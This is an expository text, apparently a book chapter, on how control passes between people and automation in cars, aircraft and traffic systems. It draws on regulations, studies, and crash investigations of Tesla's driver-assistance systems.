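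The regulation defines a separate "emergency maneuver" for immediate danger, which the system performs itself. It applies when braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. A car heading toward a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s reaches that point when it is 90 meters, or three seconds, away. Eriksson and Stanton's average across 87 takeover times was also about three seconds, so a typical driver would only just be taking over when the car hit the obstacle.

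The higher speed limit makes it harder to give enough warning. At 130 km/h, ten seconds' notice requires the system to identify a problem 361 meters ahead. If its sensors detect a stopped truck at 200 meters, the driver gets 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore ties the car's maximum speed to what its sensors can detect in the current conditions.

Under the rules, the system can still fail without warning. The rules describe a system that continuously checks for faults and checks the range of its sensors, but a system that misreads a scene may pass both checks. The driver can override the system at any time, but this helps only if the driver notices the error.

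### The jolt at the moment of transfer

Suppose a crosswind is blowing and the automation is holding the steering wheel 4° to the left to keep the car straight. The driver takes over and expects the wheel to be centered. When the automation lets go, the wheel moves 4° and the car swerves. Engineers call this a bumpy transfer, and they call a transfer bumpless if the control command doesn't jump.

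One remedy is to transfer authority gradually. The software can use the weighted average described earlier and raise the driver's weight from 0 to 1 over two seconds. In the crosswind example, the steering would change by 2° per second. But if the driver and the software disagree about which way to pass an obstacle, the average can again steer the car into it. A gradual transfer therefore suits a planned takeover better than an emergency.

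A transfer from person to machine is easier in this respect, because a computer can read the person's last command and start from there. A person can do the same only if the controls show what the automation has been doing. The driver can feel the 4° correction before taking over if the automation moves the steering wheel itself, but if it steers the front wheels separately, the driver may not learn about the correction until it disappears.

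The problem is more serious in aircraft. An autopilot can compensate for damage or ice by moving the control surfaces further and further, while the aircraft seems to fly normally. When it can no longer compensate, it disengages. The pilot then has to fly an aircraft that handles differently, with little control left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, warn that this can return control to the pilot at the worst possible time.

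### Capacity for maneuver

Eraslan and colleagues propose to time the pilot's involvement by the aircraft's capacity for maneuver. This is how much further its actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, can go before they reach their limits:

capacity = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the command to an actuator and u_max is the largest command it can carry out. If the autopilot is using 75% of the elevator's range to hold the nose up, the capacity is 0.25. If it is using the full range, the capacity is zero. With several actuators, the one closest to its limit determines the capacity.

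The journal version, *Shared control between pilots and autopilots*, presents this measure as common ground between person and machine, since people also try to keep something in reserve when a situation gets difficult. It suggests that either can handle routine flight, but that in a severe emergency people may be better at recognizing what has gone wrong, while automation responds faster.

Eraslan and colleagues tested two designs. In the traded design, a simple autopilot flies until the pilot takes over. An alert sounds when the capacity's rate of change is more than three standard deviations from its average in normal flight.

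Fifteen people, including one pilot, tried this design on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a ball representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle. During the flight, the simulated aircraft became more sluggish and began to respond with a 0.2-second delay. Each participant flew with an immediate alert, an alert based on capacity and a late alert.

| Alert | Delay after the fault | Tracking error | Increase in error around the fault |
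|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 s | 354 | 82 |
| Based on capacity | 1.1 s | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 s | 383 | 216 |

The autopilot alone had a tracking error of 478, so human control reduced the error with all three alerts. The immediate and capacity-based alerts did not differ significantly in tracking error. The main evidence for the capacity-based alert is in the last column, which Eraslan and colleagues use to measure how bumpy the transfer was. It compares the error in the ten seconds after the fault with the error in the ten seconds before it.

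That column does not measure the jolt alone. With the late alert, participants took control 6.6 seconds after the fault on average, so the autopilot was still flying, with difficulty, for most of the ten seconds. The problem is greater in a second test, which had a milder fault and only three participants. The scores were 209 for the immediate alert, 203 for the capacity-based one and 196 for the late one, but participants with the late alert took over after 11.1 seconds on average, when the measurement had already ended.

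Participants also waited for a sound rather than watching the capacity themselves, and they responded in about one second with every alert. The experiment therefore supports alerting people before a fault has developed too far, but it does not show that pilots can judge the right moment from a capacity display.

In the supervisory design, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot adjusts a setting called μ. This setting determines how strongly the autopilot avoids the last quarter of each actuator's range. When the autopilot wants to use more than 75% of the range, the software replaces its command with:

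command = (desired command + μ × 75%) / (1 + μ)

If the autopilot's command is 95%, a μ of 1 reduces it to 85%, and a μ of 19 reduces it to 76%. A higher μ preserves more capacity, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely.

Ten of the participants used this design with a simulated F-16 fighter. A first fault reduced the effectiveness of its controls to 20% of normal, and a second reduced it to 15%. The aircraft followed its path better and kept more capacity with the participants' settings than with any of three autopilots working alone. Its capacity averaged 1.16 times the target, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for the autopilots. Two of the autopilots could not handle the second fault.

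But the participants had a lot of help. Colored lines and sounds indicated how severe each fault was, and during training the experimenters had shown them the best setting for single faults of each severity. The software also gave the autopilot an estimate of the severity, which a pilot would have to provide in a real emergency. If a computer already has this information, it might be able to choose the setting itself. Eraslan and colleagues did not compare the two designs, and they call for studies with more pilots and realistic simulators.

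The supervisory design avoids the jolt of a handover because the autopilot stays engaged, but the pilot has to express an emergency as an abstract number. This may be reasonable for trained crews but seems unrealistic for drivers.

### Cooperative takeovers as a game

Capacity for maneuver indicates when the automation is running out of room, but a transfer also has costs. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) treats the decision of when to transfer control as a cooperative game in which the person and the automation try to minimize the same total cost, which includes the cost of each party's driving and an extra cost for each action either takes to transfer control.

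The two players have unequal power to change who is driving. When the person is driving, the automation can take control only if both request the transfer. When the automation is driving and only the person requests a takeover, it succeeds with probability *p*. If the automation also requests it, the takeover always succeeds. In the model, *p* represents uncertainty about the person's intent.

Suppose the rest of the trip has a cost of 10 if the automation keeps driving and 6 if the person drives. An attempt to take over adds 1 to the cost, and so does a request from the automation. If *p* is 0.5, the expected cost of an attempt without a request is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 9.

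| Probability *p* | Neither acts | Person acts alone | Person acts and automation requests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.4 | 8 |

When *p* is 0.9, the person will probably succeed alone, so a request isn't worthwhile. When *p* is 0.2, a request is valuable because it makes the takeover certain. But at 0.2 there is also a worse equilibrium in which both sides wait, because the expected cost rises from 10 to 10.2 if the person acts alone and to 11 if the machine makes a request that the person ignores. Both would do better to act together, but each must expect the other to act.

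Banik and Hovakimyan derive general rules of this kind and apply them to a simulated vehicle on a path with a curve. The best time to transfer control depends on the costs, on *p* and on whether the person or the machine is driving at the start. They did not test the method with people, and they acknowledge that *p* cannot be measured directly. In their model, a transfer takes a single time step, so a designer would have to include the seconds a real driver needs, either as a delay or as part of the cost.

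### Planning a handover before it is urgent

A system that looks far enough ahead can make urgent takeovers less common. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes using an AI planner to simulate where a car's decisions might lead. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the machine can start an action. If the planner predicts a situation that the car cannot handle reliably, it first looks for an alternative, such as changing lanes early, that would avoid a handover.

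If no alternative exists, the car asks the driver, well before the limit, to take over. A second component uses a formal description of road situations to assess how dangerous each one is, and a language generator turns that assessment into an explanation. Unlike a beep, a message that a truck ahead has an unsecured load may help the driver know where to look. The message must be short enough for the driver to understand while preparing to drive.

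Wiehr and colleagues planned to compare four versions in a driving simulator. One would give only a beep at the moment of handover. The others would add an earlier request, an explanation after the beep, or both. They proposed to measure mental workload and trust but reported no results, so it is unclear whether the explanation would help or take up time the driver needs to watch the road.

The planner can plan for a construction zone that appears in its model of the world, but not for a mattress that has just fallen off a truck. Planning can reduce the number of urgent takeovers, but the car still needs a fallback for the rest.

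### When an override may be a mistake

Drivers who take control deliberately have usually seen a reason to do so, but drivers can also take control by accident, for example by pressing the wrong pedal or moving after falling ill. UN Regulation 157 defines an override without reference to the driver's intent, as an input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active.

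A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, shows why intention matters. According to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. Data from the car indicated that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour and ended at an intersection where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight and hit a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a person inside.

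The NTSB does not say whether the driver meant to override the system, and other evidence is mixed. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police they had passed out while using Autopilot, but that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough." The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

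An Associated Press story published by Fortune (2026) took the pedal data as a sign that the software was not to blame. The data make it unlikely that the software chose the speed, but the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The data also do not settle whether the car should have been designed to accept full acceleration toward the end of a residential street.

A car could use evidence beyond the position of the pedal, such as a map showing that the road ends and a camera showing that the driver's eyes are closed. A safety filter could then limit acceleration while leaving the driver free to brake and steer. Such a limit would sometimes be wrong, for instance if the driver needed to accelerate out of another vehicle's way, and it would weaken the principle that the driver has the final say. The case for a limit is strongest where full acceleration has almost no legitimate use, as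 at the end of that street.

Control can also pass to the driver by accident without the driver noticing. If a light touch on the steering wheel turns off automatic steering, a driver who shifts position may switch it off without realizing it, leaving nobody steering. Designers can sound a distinct tone when control changes and require a firmer movement to turn off automatic steering, but requiring a firmer movement makes it harder for the driver to correct a real error quickly.

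### When taking turns is the better design

Turn-taking works best when the automation can handle long stretches by itself and predict where each one will end, as on a highway trip with a known exit. The driver can do something else for an hour, which shared control does not allow because it needs the driver's continuous input. Turn-taking also suits emergencies that develop too fast for a person to help.

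Handing control to the person works poorly when the machine reaches its limits often or without notice. If a car in city traffic needs its driver every two minutes, the driver has to stay alert anyway and cope with the transfers, which annoyed drivers in the Minneapolis study. Shared control avoids many of these transfers. It does not guarantee that the driver is paying attention, but a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can respond to an error sooner.

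The choice depends partly on distance. If a driver takes six seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s², a car moving at 30 m/s travels 180 meters before the driver acts and another 90 while braking. To stop in time, the car must detect a stationary obstacle at least 270 meters ahead. If its sensors reach only 200 meters, the designer can lower the speed, keep the driver involved throughout, or build automation that can stop safely by itself.

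Some machines can stop more safely than others. A powered wheelchair can usually stop within a second and wait for its user, so a failed handover indoors may cause only a delay. A car can also stop, but possibly in a lane of fast traffic. A driverless taxi that has stopped may be able to wait for a remote helper. An airplane cannot stop in the air, so there is good reason to keep its autopilot working alongside the pilot for as long as it can still help.

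Designers can also combine the two methods. A car could drive itself on the highway and then share the steering for several seconds before an exit, so that the driver can feel the curve and the wind before taking over completely. This would make a planned transfer less abrupt. In an urgent transfer, the driver might have to push against the automation while trying to avoid a crash, so the car would need to stop steering as soon as the driver steered firmly.

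## What the person and the machine must know about each other

A driver can correct the automation only after noticing that something is wrong, and automation tends to make noticing harder. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This remaining work is mostly watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs, and people do both badly.

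Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator who has spent months watching has had none. Operators must also take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary operation. The most reliable systems may require the most training because they give their operators the least practice. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, whose operators train for the job, whereas buyers of driver-assisted cars usually get only a manual.

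### Awareness, reliance and modes

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and predicting what comes next. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were focused on working out why a landing-gear light had not come on. Although their altimeters were working, they did not notice in time that the autopilot was no longer holding their altitude, and the plane descended into the Everglades, killing 101 people.

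Over-reliance means trusting automation more than its abilities justify. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and hit a highway barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The NTSB concluded that the driver relied too much on the system and was probably distracted by a game on a phone. The driver had told family members that the car had steered the wrong way at the same place before, but knowing about the problem did not ensure that the driver was watching when the car got there again.

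Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which people ignore or switch off automation that would have helped. In 2002, a collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit a cargo plane whose own system had told its crew to descend, and 71 people died. The rules on which instruction took priority were unclear at the time, so distrust alone does not explain the crew's choice.

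Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the automation is in. An Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. At the plane's speed, a 3.3-degree descent would have been roughly 800 feet per minute.

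A person's trust in the automation should match what it can do in the current conditions, but its limits are hard to learn from experience when failures are rare. If a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, someone who drives that far each year would see about one error a year and would have good reason to relax in between.

### Attention in partly automated cars

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues describe test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that drove very reliably for half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a garbage bag in its path. Although the experimenters had explained the system's limits and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the object but expecting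 the car to deal with it.

The experiment shows that a driver can pass checks of eye and hand position, which carmakers use as evidence of attention, and still not be ready to act. Its crash rate does not represent ordinary driving, because the experiment was designed to build up trust and then break it.

Studies on public roads suggest that attention also declines as people get used to a system. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed 20 volunteers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. After a month, those with a Volvo that kept its lane and distance were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The group was small, but the change was in the direction Bainbridge's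 argument would predict.

### What insurance records show

Studies of BMW and Nissan vehicles found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes (IIHS, 2024), so there may be no safety benefit to offset the risk from inattention. The president of IIHS called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats."

The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. The table shows figures for property damage liability claims, which cover damage to other people's vehicles and property. Edmunds reported the figures for BMW and Mini, and CleanTechnica (2024) reported those for the 2017–19 Nissan Rogue.

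| Equipment | BMW and Mini claims | Nissan Rogue claims |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 13% lower | 8% lower |
| Plus adaptive cruise control | 25% lower | No further reduction |
| Plus lane centering | About 25% lower | No further reduction |

Lane centering, the feature that makes these cars partly automated, added almost nothing in either case. IIHS also studied crash rates, but those results were less clear. Edmunds reports that rear-end crash rates were 49% lower for Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking, and 54% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation was associated with even larger reductions.

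Such data generally show which equipment a car has, but not whether the driver was using it when the car crashed. People who buy the most expensive package may also drive differently from other buyers. The studies therefore cannot rule out either a benefit or a harm from lane centering. The vehicles were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems could do better.

The evidence for emergency systems is much stronger. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, a collision warning with automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes in half, while a warning alone reduces them by 27%. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015–23 Mazdas, which found that the benefits increased when cars combined several such features. With emergency braking, the driver handles ordinary driving and the system brakes when the driver fails to. Partial automation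 reverses these roles, so the driver has to notice the machine's failures.

### Crashes with Tesla's supervised system

Tesla sells two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. It has repeatedly told drivers that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Fortune, 2024). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the system gives drivers a fair chance to intervene.

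Tesla's FSD relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduces their visibility too much and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla found that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

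These failures were largely silent. A driver squinting into the sun can see that visibility is poor, but also can't tell whether the cameras see better or worse than human eyes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, states that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and has become an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

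A separate investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars entered lanes of oncoming traffic, and others drove through red lights, at least some of them apparently after stopping first. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² travels 4 meters in its first two seconds, so even an attentive driver may react too late. The agency is asking whether such unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision." By December 2025, it knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable.

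Carmakers must also report crashes to NHTSA when a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March to 236 in July, the highest so far. Four of the July crashes killed a total of seven people. In one, three people died when a Model 3 turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle.

Other reports describe different failures. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that had stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash, in New Jersey. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more cases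 from the same federal filings.

Tesla confirmed that a system was on in these crashes, but that does not show the system caused them. A driver may have pressed the accelerator, as in the Texas crash described earlier, or another vehicle may have been at fault. In the four July reports of fatal crashes, Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's operational design domain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the filings whether the software failed, the driver failed, or each relied on the other to act.

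### Miles, roads and Tesla's own comparison

Crashes rose by 75%, from 135 to 236. If drivers also used the systems for 75% more miles, the risk per mile did not change. Researchers need the number of miles driven, which they call exposure, to tell from crash counts whether a system is getting safer or more dangerous, or how it compares with ordinary driving.

The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). At that rate, seven deaths would be expected over about 640 million miles. Even if Tesla drivers covered that distance with the systems on in July, four fatal crashes in one month would be too few to support a firm conclusion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

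In late 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles per major collision with FSD Supervised in North America, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. It defined a major collision as one that set off an airbag or similar restraint, and counted a crash against FSD if the system was active within five seconds of impact. Taken at face value, these figures would make driving with FSD about seven times as safe.

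One objection is that the comparison mixes different roads. Suppose that people crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that a driving system has no effect on safety at all. If people use it mainly on highways, it will still look much safer:

| | Share of miles on highways | Share on other roads | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the system | 90% | 10% | 3.1 million |
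| Without the system | 30% | 70% | 1.3 million |

Noah Goodall tested this with earlier Autopilot figures in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023). In the raw data, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot than without it, but only 10% lower after he accounted for Autopilot being used more on freeways. Adjusting for Tesla drivers' ages raised the estimated crash rate further. FSD is used more on city streets than Autopilot was, so the bias from road type may be smaller, but the same adjustment is still needed.

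The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes that difference, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at confusing road works, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving.

A more basic limitation is that Tesla's figure measures the driver and the software together. If a driver brakes in time to prevent the software from hitting a cyclist, the trip counts as safe driving with FSD. A low crash rate could therefore come from good software, attentive drivers, or both. If the comparison is fair, this is the right measure of a supervised system as people use it, but it is weak evidence of how safe the software would be if drivers stopped paying attention.

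### How the car monitors the driver

The supervision that these systems depend on is usually checked by the car, with sensors that detect physical signs of attention.

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | A hand turning the wheel slightly | A hand that rests without turning; a weight hung on the wheel in place of a hand |
| Touch sensor in the steering wheel | Contact with the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
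| Camera facing the driver | Head position, gaze, closed eyes | Eyes behind some sunglasses; a driver who looks at a hazard but expects the car to respond |

When the sensors detect signs of inattention, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound or vibration, and finally slows down or stops assisting. Because the warnings escalate, the first one can be mild, which makes it less annoying if the driver was in fact watching. But drivers can learn the timing. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. The drivers adapted to the warnings and did other things between them.

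IIHS has also rated the design of the safeguards that carmakers use to keep drivers attentive. Both of Tesla's systems and nine from other companies received "poor" ratings, according to Claims Journal. Because the ratings are based on design, a better score would not by itself prove that a car crashes less.

UN Regulation 171, the international rules for Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the parts of the scene that matter for driving. The car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds. If the driver does not respond, the warnings must become more insistent, and eventually the car must stop itself. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip. The regulation also forbids carmakers to describe a system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do.

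A car at 30 m/s travels 150 meters in the five seconds before the first warning, so a driver can miss a good deal. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also warn drivers more often when they are checking a mirror or a road sign. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD Supervised under this regulation in April 2026. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, which prevents outside researchers from checking how well the car's monitoring works.

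### What the driver can learn from the car

Drivers need to know whether the automation is on, what it has detected, what it is about to do and how close it is to its limits. A lit icon shows only whether the automation is on. In haptic shared control, forces on the steering wheel can convey what the automation is about to do, but not the reason for a maneuver or that a camera is blinded by glare.

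Explanations can help if they contain the right information. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some participants heard what the car was doing ("car is braking"), some heard why ("obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Participants preferred hearing only the reason, and those who did drove better. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings, perhaps because it was a lot to take in.

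When a car brakes on its own, the driver can already feel it braking, so a message is more useful if it explains why. A message that annoys drivers may not last in a commercial car, even if it improves safety, because they will look for a way to turn it off.

Displays can also show how well the automation is working. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, had 59 people ride in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who saw a display of bars indicating the car's ability to keep driving trusted the car less than the others did and took control faster when necessary, but they spent more time looking away from the road. This is close to what a designer would want in a car that allows the driver to look away. In a Level 2 car, where the driver must keep watching, the same display could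 encourage inattention.

A display of this kind also depends on the automation's estimate of its own ability. In the visibility crashes, FSD often failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, so a display that correctly showed its estimate would have falsely reassured the driver. The form of an alert matters too. NHTSA has asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road can hear a chime but may not see a yellow message. One reason for the change might be that drivers could start to ignore chimes if there are too many. NHTSA has requested any studies behind the change.

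Advertising and public statements can shape a driver's expectations before the car displays anything. In its letter, the agency quotes 15 examples and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is Elon Musk's reply to a driver who asked about texting while using FSD: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Another is a company post about FSD driving in "whiteout conditions". A driver who believed these statements might reasonably treat a warning to watch the road as a formality.

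### A model of mutual beliefs

In *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024) try to describe misunderstandings between people and machines systematically. They represent both in the same way. Each has beliefs about the world, which can be wrong and which carry a level of confidence. A machine's "belief" is an estimate or setting in its software. Each also needs information about the other's state, abilities and intentions. They note that several aircraft have crashed because the pilots misjudged the state of the autopilot.

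The model divides each party, which it calls an ego system, into seven levels:

1. values and rules
2. reflection, or checking whether beliefs are consistent
3. high-level plans
4. strategies
5. maneuvers
6. reflexes
7. monitoring of its own health and equipment

It describes the surroundings in a parallel set of levels, including social customs, laws and the plans of other people and machines. At each level, an engineer can then ask what the person and the machine each believe, what is true, and what information would resolve any differences.

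*A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II* (Bengler, Damm and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to a simulated flight that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins recorded. Three pilots were taking a Boeing 727 from Sacramento to Los Angeles with the autopilot on. They were passing 19,000 feet and wanted to climb to 33,000. The captain was handling the radio, the first officer was flying, and the second officer was doing paperwork.

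The captain asked the controller for permission to climb. Expecting a yes, the first officer reached for the knob that sets the assigned altitude, but the controller instead told them to contact Oakland Center on a frequency of 132.8 megahertz. The first officer's hand went back. What followed took only a few seconds:

| Event | Captain's belief | First officer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The controller gives the new frequency | There is a new frequency, but the number is uncertain | The frequency is 132.8, and the captain will repeat it to the controller |
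| The captain says nothing for 2.5 seconds | Still uncertain | The captain may have missed the number |
| The two look at each other | The first officer is expecting something | The captain looks puzzled and needs the number |
| The first officer says "thirty two eight" | It is probably 132.8 | The captain has now heard it |
| The captain asks for confirmation, and both other pilots give it | It is 132.8, with high confidence | They now agree |

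Pilots normally repeat a controller's instructions, so the captain's silence was informative. In the model, this custom belongs to the social surroundings and leads the first officer to expect a reply. The mismatch between that expectation and the silence appears at the level of reflection. Listening to the controller was not the first officer's job at that moment, but it gave the crew a second source for the number.

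A similar problem arose on the new frequency. The controller approved the climb and told the crew to expedite it. The captain repeated the altitude to the controller, then admitted to the others having missed the last part of the message, which the first officer supplied. By then, the second officer was looking up the maximum safe thrust in the performance tables, and soon pushed the thrust levers forward.

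The autopilot had no part in these repairs. Its reflection consisted of comparing data from redundant sensors, which could reveal a faulty altimeter but not a misheard word. It had been flying on the assumption of a steady, efficient climb until the pilots overrode it with more thrust. The pilots knew why they had to climb faster, but the autopilot received only the new settings. If the crew had entered the wrong altitude, the autopilot could not have discovered the mistake through conversation.

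The same analysis applies to a car driving into low sun. The software may fail to detect a vehicle ahead and register the lane as empty. It may also register its cameras as working normally, so it gives no warning. The driver trusts the software to detect vehicles, while its designers assumed that the driver would be watching. Better cameras could correct the first error, a better check on the cameras could correct the second, and an attentive driver could make up for both. The crash happens if all these protections fail together, which is more likely when the driver takes the absence of a warning to mean that the software is working.

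Bengler and colleagues reconstructed the pilots' beliefs from recordings afterward, but a car would have to estimate its driver's beliefs as events unfold. Bengler and colleagues propose that "virtual twins", or computer models of the human and technical partners, could help select what to communicate when time is short. A driver's virtual twin would have to infer beliefs from the same gaze and steering data that did not reveal which drivers were unprepared on Victor and colleagues' test track.

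Their design principles also assume professional or semi-professional operators who have trained with the system and know its limits. The cockpit crew recovered through a shared vocabulary, fixed roles and the habit of repeating instructions. A driver and a car have few equivalents. The car could require the driver to confirm an important message by pressing a button, but this would show only that the driver had noticed the message, and drivers who saw it often would probably learn to press the button without reading.

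## One operator and many machines: traffic control and driverless fleets

A driver supervises one car and can see the road directly. A control-room worker may be responsible for hundreds of traffic signals, and a remote helper for dozens of driverless taxis. Nobody can watch that many machines closely, so software handles the routine cases and people handle the exceptions, which works only if few exceptions come up at once.

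### How a city shares control of its signals

The simplest traffic signals follow a timetable. Adaptive signals measure the traffic and change their timing to suit it. In Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a computer at each intersection repeats four steps every few seconds:

1. Detectors count the approaching vehicles, and the software estimates when each will arrive.
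2. The software groups vehicles that are close together into platoons.
3. It compares the orders in which the platoons could cross, and adds up the waiting time that each order would cause.
4. It sets the lights for the start of the best order and sends neighboring intersections a forecast of the traffic coming their way.

Suppose the main street has a green light, two cars are waiting on the side street, and a platoon of ten cars is 10 seconds away on the main street. Cars cross at a rate of one every 2 seconds, and changing the lights takes 5 seconds. If the main street stays green, the platoon clears the intersection after 30 seconds and the side street gets a green light after 35. If the side street goes first, its cars start after 5 seconds and finish after 9. The main street is green again after 14 seconds, so each car in the platoon is delayed by 4 seconds.

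| Choice | Total wait, platoon 10 s away | Total wait, platoon 5 s away |
|---|---|---|
| Main street keeps its green light | 2 × 35 = 70 s | 2 × 30 = 60 s |
| Side street goes first | 10 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 50 s | 10 × 9 + 2 × 5 = 100 s |

The side street should go first if the platoon is 10 seconds away, but not if it is 5 seconds away.

The answer also depends on what officials tell the software to count. Suppose one of the ten approaching vehicles is a bus carrying 40 people, and every car carries one person. If the software counts people instead of vehicles, letting the side street go first causes 206 seconds of waiting, compared with 70 for the other choice, so the main street keeps its green light.

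In 2012, Surtrac's developers tested it at nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. In timed drives through the area, travel time fell by about a quarter and time spent waiting by about 40%, compared with the previous signal timing. The size of these gains depends partly on how good the old timing was, and the drives did not measure how long pedestrians waited.

Control-room staff can typically change the signal plan, hold a green light for an ambulance, or limit how long any street has to wait. They cannot give a green light to two streams of traffic that would collide. In American signal cabinets, a separate monitor checks the lights and switches them to flashing if it detects a conflict. This monitor acts as a safety filter on both the software and the staff.

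Police officers can override the signals on the spot. Many signal cabinets have a panel where an officer can set the lights to flashing or change them with a hand-held button. An officer can also stand in the intersection and direct traffic, and drivers must then obey the officer instead of the lights. The adaptive software may have no information about this, so if an officer holds back cars that have a green light, it may forecast platoons that never arrive at the next intersection.

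Drivers can also ignore advice. Suppose a crash leaves a highway able to carry 600 fewer cars an hour, and a parallel street has room for 600 more. If 3,000 drivers an hour pass a sign recommending the street, the advice works when 20% of them follow it. If only 5% do, the highway still has 450 cars an hour too many, and if half do, the street gets 900 an hour more than it can carry. Staff therefore have to predict how many drivers will comply, and that number may change once people learn that the detour is slow.

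### A computer that coaches the driver

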